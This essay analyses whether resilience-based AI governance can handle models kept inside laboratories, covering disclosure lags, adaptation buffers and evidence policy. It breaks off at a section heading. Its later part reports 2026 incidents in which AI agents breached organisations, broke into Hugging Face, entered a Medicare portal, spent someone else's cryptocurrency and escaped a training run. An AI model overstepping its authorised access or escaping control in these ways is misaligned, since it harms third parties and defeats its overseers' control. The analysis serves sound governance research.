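# Can resilience-based AI governance respond to capabilities that are never released?

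## Background: resilience as a way to govern AI

Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm, recover and adapt. A resilience policy for a new technology prepares for shocks instead of trying to forbid every cause of them. Engineers, ecologists and disaster planners used the idea before lawyers applied it to emerging technologies, and it now has advocates in AI policy. The American research organisation RAND proposed it as the central goal of public policy in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026), in contrast to the do-nothing approach to social media and the wait-and-see approach to AI so far.

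The case for resilience-based governance is that nobody can say with much confidence which harms AI will cause. A government that follows this approach therefore strengthens its general defences, watches for harms and new capabilities, and adjusts its policies as they appear. The government can observe most of these only after a company has released a model and people have begun to use it.

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model much stronger than any on sale and uses it only in-house, where its engineers give it programming and research work every day. No customer has access to it, no regulator has tested it, and no attacker has tried to use it for fraud or sabotage. Adaptive policy usually relies on reports of harm, usage figures and studies by outside researchers, and none of these exist for this model. Whether adaptive policy can respond to a model that only its maker has used depends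 partly on what resilience includes, and its advocates do not all agree on that.

### Four approaches to a new technology

In *Resilience*, Marchant and Stevens (2017), two legal scholars at Arizona State University, divided the governance of emerging technologies into four approaches. Resilience-based AI governance builds on this scheme.

In risk analysis, scientists estimate a danger from the available data, and regulators then reduce it to an acceptable level. This works reasonably well for a new chemical that a laboratory can test on cells and animals, but badly when scientists must fill gaps in the data with assumptions. Estimates of the risk from furans and dioxins, for example, can differ 1,600-fold on the same experimental evidence. Under precaution, regulators restrict a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. In Marchant and Stevens's view, this approach usually ignores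 what society loses by going without the technology. Liability makes whoever caused an injury pay for it. It requires no forecast, but the injured person has to prove the cause, and the firm responsible may be bankrupt before the injury appears. Resilience limits the extent and duration of harm once something has gone wrong.

| | Lets the technology go ahead | Restricts or penalises it |
|---|---|---|
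| Acts before harm | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
| Acts after harm | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (an accident with an autonomous car) |

The examples are Marchant and Stevens's own. Resilience belongs in the lower row because it takes effect afterwards, although officials and companies have to plan it in advance. Marchant and Stevens list eight procedural tools for resilience, which help authorities notice trouble and react, and six substantive ones, which limit the damage. Several of the fourteen work only on products that have reached the market. Post-market monitoring looks for harm among users, and a recall takes back a product that users already have, so neither applies to a model that has not been released. Emergency powers, stockpiles and kill switches can be used before a product is sold, but whoever holds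 them has to learn that there is a reason to use them.

Marchant and Stevens assigned AI to resilience because in 2017 they judged the risk from superintelligence "diffuse and distant" and the benefits of AI large. They treated research that makes the H5N1 influenza virus more contagious differently. If the virus escaped, the result could be an irreversible catastrophe, so they would allow the research only under the strictest safeguards, if at all. Their scheme therefore already applies precaution to a danger that begins in a laboratory rather than with a product on the market. The ASU College of Law's summary of the article also stated that resilience cannot and should not entirely replace risk analysis and precaution. If an unreleased AI model could do serious and irreversible damage from inside the company that made it, their 2017 reasoning would count against governing it by resilience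 alone.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor adopted the scheme in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. In their view, AI is a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and its large economic and social effects will take decades, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did. This makes them gradualists, meaning people who expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, through adoption by people and organisations, however fast capabilities grow.

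They distinguish steps that public discussion tends to treat as one. Invention yields new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often with changes to organisations, laws and habits. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate this sequence with language models, then an AI code editor, then individuals who create simple apps with AI, and finally "extreme personalization".

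Each step faces delays. In medicine, they come from safety concerns. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Elsewhere, habit slows adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Electric power took about forty years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and way of working around it. The argument does not depend on the AI adoption figures, which are now old.

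All these cases concern organisations that take up a technology made by someone else. A laboratory that uses its own model for its own research skips many of the steps to adoption. It needs no finished product or hospital approval, and its engineers are likely to start using the model quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest some limits on research itself, such as the cost of computing and researchers' tendency to concentrate on popular ideas, but their case does not rest on these. They intend their main argument to hold however fast methods improve, so it concerns the world outside the laboratory.

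### The resilience programme

Narayanan and Kapoor choose resilience largely because, like Marchant and Stevens, they think nobody can reliably establish the risks of AI before deployment. They also object to relying on probability estimates. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from many past accidents, but there is no comparable record for an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore argue that policymakers should prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out wrong, and that people with different values can accept.

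Their idea of resilience is somewhat broader than the one they inherited. It combines action before and after harm, and it covers shocks that may or may not hurt anyone, such as a sudden increase in what attackers can do or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Because a model can be stolen without being released, their scheme can treat unreleased models as a source of shocks, although they say little about such models.

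The measures fall into four groups:

- protection for the foundations of democracy, such as the free press and equitable labour markets, against shocks of any origin;
- the groundwork for defence and good policy, including research funding, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems;
- direct preparations, among them early warning systems, defences against known risks, reporting of adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers;
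- competition, open model releases, wide access to AI for defenders, and several regulators in place of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the first three groups are worthwhile whatever the future of AI. They recommend caution with the fourth, which could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever existed.

Keeping a model in-house weakens some of these groups of measures more than others. A free press and a competent civil service are useful whether or not a company releases its models. Transparency rules and whistleblower protection can apply to what a company does internally if lawmakers write them that way. But a company that keeps its best model to itself has ruled out open release and wide access for defenders, who therefore cannot practise with it.

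Since the programme relies on noticing trouble in time, Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a policy goal. They compare one kind of AI risk to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but this reflected incomplete measurements, and further observation resolved the uncertainty. They think the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users with disastrous results, is uncertain in the same way. The true risk may be zero, and research can help to find out. They therefore call for "evidence-seeking policies", meaning rules that produce public information about the use, risks and failures of AI. They also want governments to fund research on how criminals and other hostile users actually employ AI, to tell researchers which evidence would be useful, and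 to judge any AI policy partly by how much people learn from it. They argue that existing sources are weak. For example, the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported failures, draws on news stories, so its contents depend on what the news covers.

The asteroid comparison is less reassuring for a model in private use. Anyone with a good enough telescope can observe an asteroid, but outsiders can observe a model inside a company only if the company grants them access or a law compels it to.

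### The premise about deployment

The whole programme rests on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, made in the essay, that the benefits and risks of AI arise "primarily" from deployment rather than development. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, drops the qualifier: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." They argue that a long causal chain connects a new capability to its effect on society, and that people and institutions can intervene at many points along it, so the speed of capability development is less worrying. They apply this argument even to AI that improves itself, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if that happens.

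How the thesis applies to unreleased models depends on what "deployed" means. If it means launched to customers, the thesis implies that a model used only inside its developer's offices carries little risk, which is an empirical claim that may be false. If it means any use for real work, the in-house model is already deployed. The thesis then survives but is much less reassuring, because the buyers, insurers, professional bodies and sector regulators who would normally constrain how a capability is used have no part in the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system will have to work well in less critical settings before anyone trusts it in consequential ones, but inside a laboratory the developer both sets that test and judges the result.

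The essay excludes military AI on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that call for a separate analysis. A commercial laboratory's unreleased model is not classified, but outsiders know roughly as little about it.

Narayanan also does not think institutions currently move fast enough. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, he recalled that research and policy took well over a decade to catch up with the effects of social media. He said governments will have to respond faster to AI, though he thinks the normal tools of policymaking are still adequate.

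### Internal deployment and three kinds of unreleased model

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, for research, coding or other work, whether or not the company ever releases it. "Internally deployed" and "unreleased" have different meanings, because a company can keep using a model internally after launch, and a trained model that sits idle on a server is unreleased but not deployed.

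A model may simply not be released yet. Every commercial model goes through such a period between the end of training and its launch. Outsiders will get the usual evidence about the model, but late, and how much the delay matters depends on how much the model can do in the meantime. A few weeks may matter little, but a year is a long time if the developer is using the model to build a better one.

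Developers share other models only with selected partners, such as security firms or government agencies. These partners use the model directly and could raise an alarm. But the developer chooses them, keeps their number small, and may require confidentiality. What they learn also depends on how they use the model. A bank that searches its own software for flaws will learn little about how the same model performs in a biology laboratory.

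A model that a company never releases produces no evidence from the market. The company might keep it because it costs too much to run for customers, because it looks too dangerous to sell, or because it is worth more as a research tool than as a product. Outsiders may still be affected by it, for instance through later models it helped to build, without being able to trace those effects back to it. Faster institutions would help when a release is delayed, but not when they never learn that the model exists.

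### STABL

Narayanan and Kapoor have since founded an organisation for their programme with Rishi Bommasani, the non-profit Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), announced in November 2026. In its founding statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take advanced AI to be transformative but expect slow human and organisational change to hold back its effects more than any shortage of capability. They favour a broad portfolio of defences, of which alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, is only one. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and argue that it must become central. They also plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, so they do not propose to wait for harm before investigating.

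In the statement, Kapoor and colleagues also say they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They give this as a reason to work on defences beyond alignment and beyond limits on who may have the technology. They may well be right about most models, but the strongest model at a given time could be an exception if its developer keeps it in-house.

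## How a warning becomes a response, and how long that takes

Adaptive policy works as a loop. It starts with a signal, such as an incident report or a test result, and someone works out what it means. If the danger passes a threshold, an authority or a company chooses a protective measure, carries it out and watches how well it works. When a company keeps a model in-house, the loop loses some, but not all, of its inputs.

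| Step | Inputs that depend on release | Inputs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Customer complaints, press coverage, independent research | The developer's own tests, staff reports, tests by invited outsiders |
| Interpretation | Comparison of many users' experiences | Expert review of the developer's records |
| Threshold | Injuries to customers, number of users | Test scores, computing power, incidents inside the company |
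| Measure | Product recalls, limits on customers' access | Software repairs, stockpiles, limits on internal use |

Once an AI system is released, people can complain or write about it without the developer's permission. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists five sources of information about a released system: its entry into the market, user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors. None of these is available for a model used only internally.

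Interpretation is harder too, because the in-house system may be very different from the product. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let these systems change code or start training runs. Tests of the public chatbot are therefore weak evidence of what the internal system can do. Kwon and Casper also point out that an internal system can change continuously, since no customers need a stable version. Even a careful assessment may therefore be out of date within a month.

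An evidence-triggered rule takes effect only when a stated kind of evidence appears, so thresholds matter most for this kind of rule. An in-house model can never trigger a rule that requires evidence of injured customers. A rule based on a test result can apply to such a model, provided someone runs the test and reports the score.

The last step depends least on whether the model is released. A water company can repair its software either way, although it cannot use an unreleased model to look for the flaws. This step is hard to do quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience requires the government to pass laws, allocate money, coordinate agencies, build early warning systems and get information quickly to the people who run the defences. They add that the US federal government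 is not known for doing these things well, and blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedure.

### The timing condition

Let v be the time at which outsiders who can act learn of a capability, and h the earliest time at which that capability can do harm. Let R be the response time, meaning the time defenders or authorities need to put a protective measure in place once they know of the danger. They can be ready before the harm only if

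h − v ≥ R.

If defenders learn of a capability in March and attackers can first use it in September, defenders have six months, which is enough time for a four-month repair programme but not an eight-month one. Even a measure finished in time may not work. Some parts of resilience, such as backups and stocks of protective equipment, are useful without any specific warning, as long as somebody has already paid for them.

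R ends when the protection is in place, which can be well after someone has found the remedy. For example, when the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, they publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in October 2026, on its *Open-weight models* page, that GLM-5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Publishing the remedy can therefore bring h forward while users are still waiting for the update. Less well-equipped organisations take longer to protect themselves. Papadatos, a critic of open release, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a hospital cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

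In an ordinary release, most outsiders learn of a capability on launch day. How long they then have to respond depends on the harm. Gradualists expect firms to take years to reorganise around a new technology, which would give governments years to deal with job losses. Criminals don't have to reorganise first, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. For misuse, h may fall within days of v, and protection then depends on the developer's safeguards and existing defences.

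A developer can also release a model to defenders first, so that v comes well before h. Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of government restrictions on release but accept that evaluations before deployment could, if done well, give defenders more time. The defenders' advantage lasts until attackers steal the model or obtain an equivalent one from another developer.

The condition cannot be met if harm occurs inside the laboratory, or spreads from it, before anyone outside knows about the capability. Suppose a model in internal use causes damage in April and outsiders first learn of the capability in June. Then h − v is minus two months. Since R cannot be less than zero, even an instant response would be too late to prevent that damage. A fast response could still limit further damage, and recovery is part of resilience. Preventing the initial harm would have required earlier disclosure, stronger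 safeguards inside the company, or general defences that happened to work against it.

This case limits adaptive governance, but the approach can still be of some use for unreleased models. How useful it is depends largely on how often an internal model can do serious harm before outsiders hear of it, which cannot be determined from the timing condition.

### What a disclosure lag hides

The disclosure lag, L, is the time between a capability or incident arising inside a developer and responsible outsiders learning of it. If the capability arises at time c, outsiders learn of it at c + L, and the timing condition becomes

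L + R ≤ h − c.

A month's delay in disclosure therefore does as much harm as a month's delay in the response. Governments could work for years to make their agencies faster and lose the entire gain because developers became slower to inform them.

The developer may also improve its models during the lag of L months. If capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) before outsiders learn of the earlier level.

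| Doubling time, d | Growth during a 2-month lag | Growth during a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 months | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 64 times |

These figures are illustrative and assume that a single number captures capability and grows exponentially at a steady rate. The 5.7-month doubling time, for the period since 2024, comes from a Lyptus Research study that tested hacking ability on 291 tasks, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The one-month row is hypothetical and represents a future in which AI speeds up its own development, where even a short lag would leave outsiders with a badly outdated picture.

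Lyptus measured a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%. The length is the time a skilled person would need for the task. The model usually works much faster than a person, so the time horizon is not how long it can work alone, although people often read it that way. METR, a research organisation, developed the measure. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the human times are probably too long, because the people who do the test tasks have less context than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs.

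The measurements are also imprecise. METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks alone often leaves an uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. The suite has only about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. Fitting the curve in a different but reasonable way can lower a recent model's 50% horizon by up to 35%. With errors this large, even an evaluator with full access might struggle to detect growth of 1.4 times, the amount a two-month lag hides when d is four months.

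How a model is used can matter more than how recent the information about it is. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of 3.1 hours in Lyptus's tests when it could use two million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. With ten million tokens, its horizon rose to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that difference equals about ten months of progress. An outsider who knows which model a company has, but not how much computing it uses on each task, could therefore be as wrong as someone whose information is ten months old.

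Doubling a model's time horizon does not necessarily double the danger. A small gain may let a model complete an attack it used to fail halfway through, while a large gain in programming may add nothing to biological risk. The formula helps show how quickly a lag becomes serious when progress accelerates, but it is unsuitable for estimating harm.

### Adaptation buffers

A capability that appears in one laboratory usually becomes available elsewhere later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between its first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

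Toner's argument starts from two opposite trends in cost. Each new best model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few companies with enormous computing clusters. To keep terrorists from getting a particular capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, it must watch more and more people as the cost falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and any large landowner came under suspicion. She therefore thinks permanent restriction would be both ineffective and oppressive, and that a delay is valuable mainly for what people do during it.

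Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already proposed something similar in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They recommend it partly because controlling who develops AI gets harder as the number of developers grows. Their definition is better suited to a capability that is spreading than to one that a single company keeps to itself.

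The time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models gives a rough idea of the buffer's length. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. Its researchers compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag was six months under a stricter rule, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

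The estimated lag between open and closed models is somewhat longer for hacking ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on narrow tasks, but only one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. AISI warned that these results do not predict how soon open models will reproduce the larger jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

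Open models may trail the leading models by more than the four months Epoch AI estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI gives a similar reason for thinking its estimate is too low, and adds that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. It measures from a model's release, so the four months exclude any earlier period of internal use.

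Whether that earlier period shortens the defenders' buffer depends on how other developers catch up. If they mostly learn from the released model, for instance by training their own models on its answers, a later release delays attackers as well as defenders, and defenders still get about four months. But if other developers make the same advance independently, the timing of their open model doesn't depend on that release, and each month the leading developer waits to disclose the capability leaves defenders one month less to prepare. With a buffer of four months from the capability's first appearance and a disclosure lag of two, defenders would have two months left. If the leading developer never disclosed the capability, defenders might first learn of it from a model that anyone could already download.

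Toner values the current practice of keeping frontier models' weights private because it delays wide availability. This lengthens the buffer, but the buffer is wasted if companies also keep the capability itself secret. A company can protect the weights and still tell defenders what the model can do.

Four to seven months is enough for a software company to repair many flaws, but far too short for some other measures. Toner's examples also include training the operators of critical infrastructure and developing a universal flu vaccine, which are unlikely to be finished within half a year if they start only after a warning. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities is "at most a few months" and conclude that investment in resilience is urgent. So short a gap supports their conclusion, but it also means that much of this investment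 has to come before the specific warning.

Better forecasts are therefore one of Toner's two ways to lengthen the buffer, along with limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability. She welcomes company trials that measure how much a model helps people with the work of making a biological weapon. OpenAI said in the system card, or safety report, for its product Deep Research that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that danger had already begun. A reliable forecast can put v before the capability exists. But the evidence for such a forecast often comes from the developer's own tests, so it is most useful when the company publishes results before they become alarming.

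Toner doubts that buffers would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and geopolitical turmoil. She also limits her argument to misuse, and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control. Such systems could cause harm before their capabilities spread, so the open-weight lag does not show how much time remains.

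### Who controls the evidence

All this assumes that evidence reaches someone who will act on it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that when a government waits for strong evidence before acting, it favours whoever controls that evidence. They mention Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, which they attribute to its public relations interests. Users had at least seen Bing Chat's behaviour, but with an in-house model, outsiders might not know there was anything to report.

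Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. Even evidence gathered in good faith can mislead when a disaster has no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* had launched successfully nine times before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues count this record among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings.

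Part of the criticism targets people who now advocate resilience. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Bommasani, Narayanan and fifteen other researchers, argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues found the article's milestones too vague, noting that it called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting but gave regulators no particular role in setting these up.

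Casper and colleagues base their own solution on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a rule that requires nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Their fifteen proposals include risk assessments, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and registration of frontier systems with a government body whether or not the developer will release them.

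Narayanan and Kapoor in effect reply that they want this too. The "evidence-seeking policies" in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute are meant to correct the shortage of evidence, so it would be unfair to say they are just waiting for proof. The two sides agree on much of the reporting they want, and differ more over what a government should do while that evidence is being gathered. Narayanan and Kapoor require a stronger justification for restrictions based on anticipated harm, while Casper and colleagues worry that a high standard will leave serious risks unaddressed until it is too late.

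If such rules cover internal use, registration could reveal that an unreleased system exists, and an incident report could reveal its failures. Developers may object to the paperwork or fear that it will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that policymakers would adopt stricter rules only if they concluded from the information that such rules were needed.

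A duty only to hand over existing documents would be too weak, because a developer could comply by not doing any risk assessments. It would have a reason to avoid them, since lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opposing lawyer could later use in court.

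## What stayed inside the laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Cases that eventually became public give some idea of how long the disclosure lag is. The lag is measured from the first known internal use of a model or, for an incident, from the first known misbehaviour. The starting dates for capabilities are probably too late, because a capability can emerge during training, before any employee uses the model for work.

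### Capabilities

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, has the best-documented history. Early training results suggested it would be unusually capable, so Anthropic reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, a step it had not taken with any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff gained access to an early version on 24 February. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model, and METR ran its own tests in March. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after the first internal use. METR published its result on 8 May.

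When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, largely because of the model's hacking ability. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general release. The system card for that generation, which covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, is dated 9 June, about three and a half months after staff began using Mythos Preview.

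Anthropic tracks its progress on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scores are not directly comparable to the public ones. By its calculation, its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, which the company held back, scored 5.8 points above that trend, a gain that would have taken about five months at the earlier rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview and sold to customers, was only one point above the trend, within the margin of error. The best Anthropic model that customers could use was therefore about four and a half points behind Mythos Preview, or four months of progress at the earlier rate. Anyone who judged Anthropic by the models on sale would have concluded that it was still improving at its usual pace.

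The exact size of the jump is uncertain. METR put the 50% time horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but METR's tasks are too short to measure the upper end. Anthropic attributed the gain to causes other than AI speeding up the company's research. It also concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview stayed below its threshold for automated research.

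No starting date is public for OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model. Outsiders heard of its work in September 2026, when OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The size of the batch suggests that the model had been at work for some time. Mathematicians can examine the manuscripts without using the model, which makes them better evidence than a company's claim alone. But finished papers are weak evidence of how often the model fails or what it can do outside mathematics. OpenAI had reported in July on misbehaviour by an internal model built for long tasks. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a commentary from the blog of a software-testing executive, calls that model "the Erdős one",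 after the mathematician Paul Erdős. It may or may not be the model that wrote the manuscripts.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the model because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Outsiders who had expected to examine the model within weeks no longer had a release date for it. By November, the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also uncertain, according to Inc. Russia.

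OpenAI was quicker to reveal what another unreleased model could do. It ran a forthcoming cybersecurity model on the Linux operating system in mid-October and published the results on 4 November, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws*. The run took about 30 hours, so OpenAI had the results for most of the roughly three weeks before it published them. It is unknown how long the model had existed before the run.

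| Model | First known date inside | When outsiders learned | Who told whom | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | March | Anthropic gave testers access | 5 to 35 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April | Anthropic told the public | 42 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Unknown | September, with manuscripts on 6 October | OpenAI told the public | Unknown |
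| GPT-6.1 Astra (shelving) | Unknown | 28 September | The press told the public | Unknown |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity model | Mid-October | 4 November | OpenAI told the public | At least about 3 weeks |

Only Mythos Preview has firm dates for both the start and the end of its lag, and Anthropic chose both. The lag was at most five weeks for the testers and six for everyone else. If Anthropic had followed the custom of publishing a system card only when a model goes on sale, the public might have waited until June.

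### The gap between the frontier and the public

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan claim that the public is at most a few months behind the frontier. That claim depends on open-weight models and on leading laboratories selling access to their systems.

Mythos Preview fits the claim. About three and a half months passed between its first internal use and the general release of a similar model, and in April the gap in capability equaled about four months of progress. The gap is longer if "publicly available" means that anyone can download the model. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail by four months, and adding this to the period before general release would give a total of seven or eight months. That is well short of years, but longer than "a few months" usually means.

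The two OpenAI models with unknown starting dates provide no such support. Their gaps were still open when outsiders heard of them, so outsiders could put a minimum on their length but not a maximum. A model that its developer never sells could keep its lead until a rival catches up, and outsiders would have trouble telling when that happened. Kapoor and Narayanan may also mean by "frontier" the best models that companies have announced. In that case their claim could be true of the market without applying to models that companies keep secret.

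If a model eventually goes on sale, the disclosure lag can be no longer than the time to release. But even in three and a half months, a developer's capabilities would grow by a factor of about 1.8 if they doubled every four months.

### Incidents

The record of incidents is longer, and most of it concerns AI agents, systems that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Most of the dated cases involve OpenAI, perhaps because it has published more reports and attracted more investigation than its rivals. The dates in the table are in 2026.

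| Incident | First known date | When outsiders learned | Who told whom | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | April | 30 July | Anthropic told the public | 91 to 120 days |
| Breach involving Google | May | September | Google confirmed it | 3 to 5 months |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German-language wiki | 24 May | 4 September | Researchers and Reuters told the public | 103 days |
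| OpenAI's agents enter a Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | OpenAI told the government concerned | 84 days |
| An OpenAI model spends from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | Mid-October | OpenAI told the public | About 16 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (source) | Hugging Face told the public, then both companies did | 5 days, 10 days |
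| An OpenAI agent escapes from a training run | 20 September | 25 September | OpenAI told the public | 5 days |

The median lag is a little over three months, but seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. The end dates also mark different events. The Medicare date is when a government learned of the case, but most of the others are when the first public account appeared, and a regulator or victim may have known earlier.

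Claude models breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Two of the models involved have publicly known names, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and the third was an internal model. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California's lawsuit cites access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

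#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, detected an intruder in its systems and announced on 16 July that it was an autonomous agent. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased frontier model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. An unreleased model had therefore caused harm outside the company that built it before the public knew which company that was.

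Hugging Face had gone public first, but accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* gives OpenAI's chronology, in which the company noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July, stopped its cybersecurity tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. But in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, the state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI saw trouble in its own systems but needed information from Hugging Face to understand it.

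There were earlier signs inside OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports the state's allegation that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff took the activity for part of a capability test. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that after an outage on 4 July it opened a security incident on 5 July and later resumed the tests.

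An outside assessor who had received the alert of 27 June would have had two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping a test takes much less time than that, so the timing condition could have been met. But the assessor would also have had to recognise the danger. OpenAI's staff knew the tests well and still misread the alert, and an outsider might have done the same.

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI defends itself by saying that it disclosed the incident the day after identifying it. The dates support this. Most of the ten days passed before OpenAI understood what its agents had done, so a strict legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would have made little difference.

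#### The German wiki

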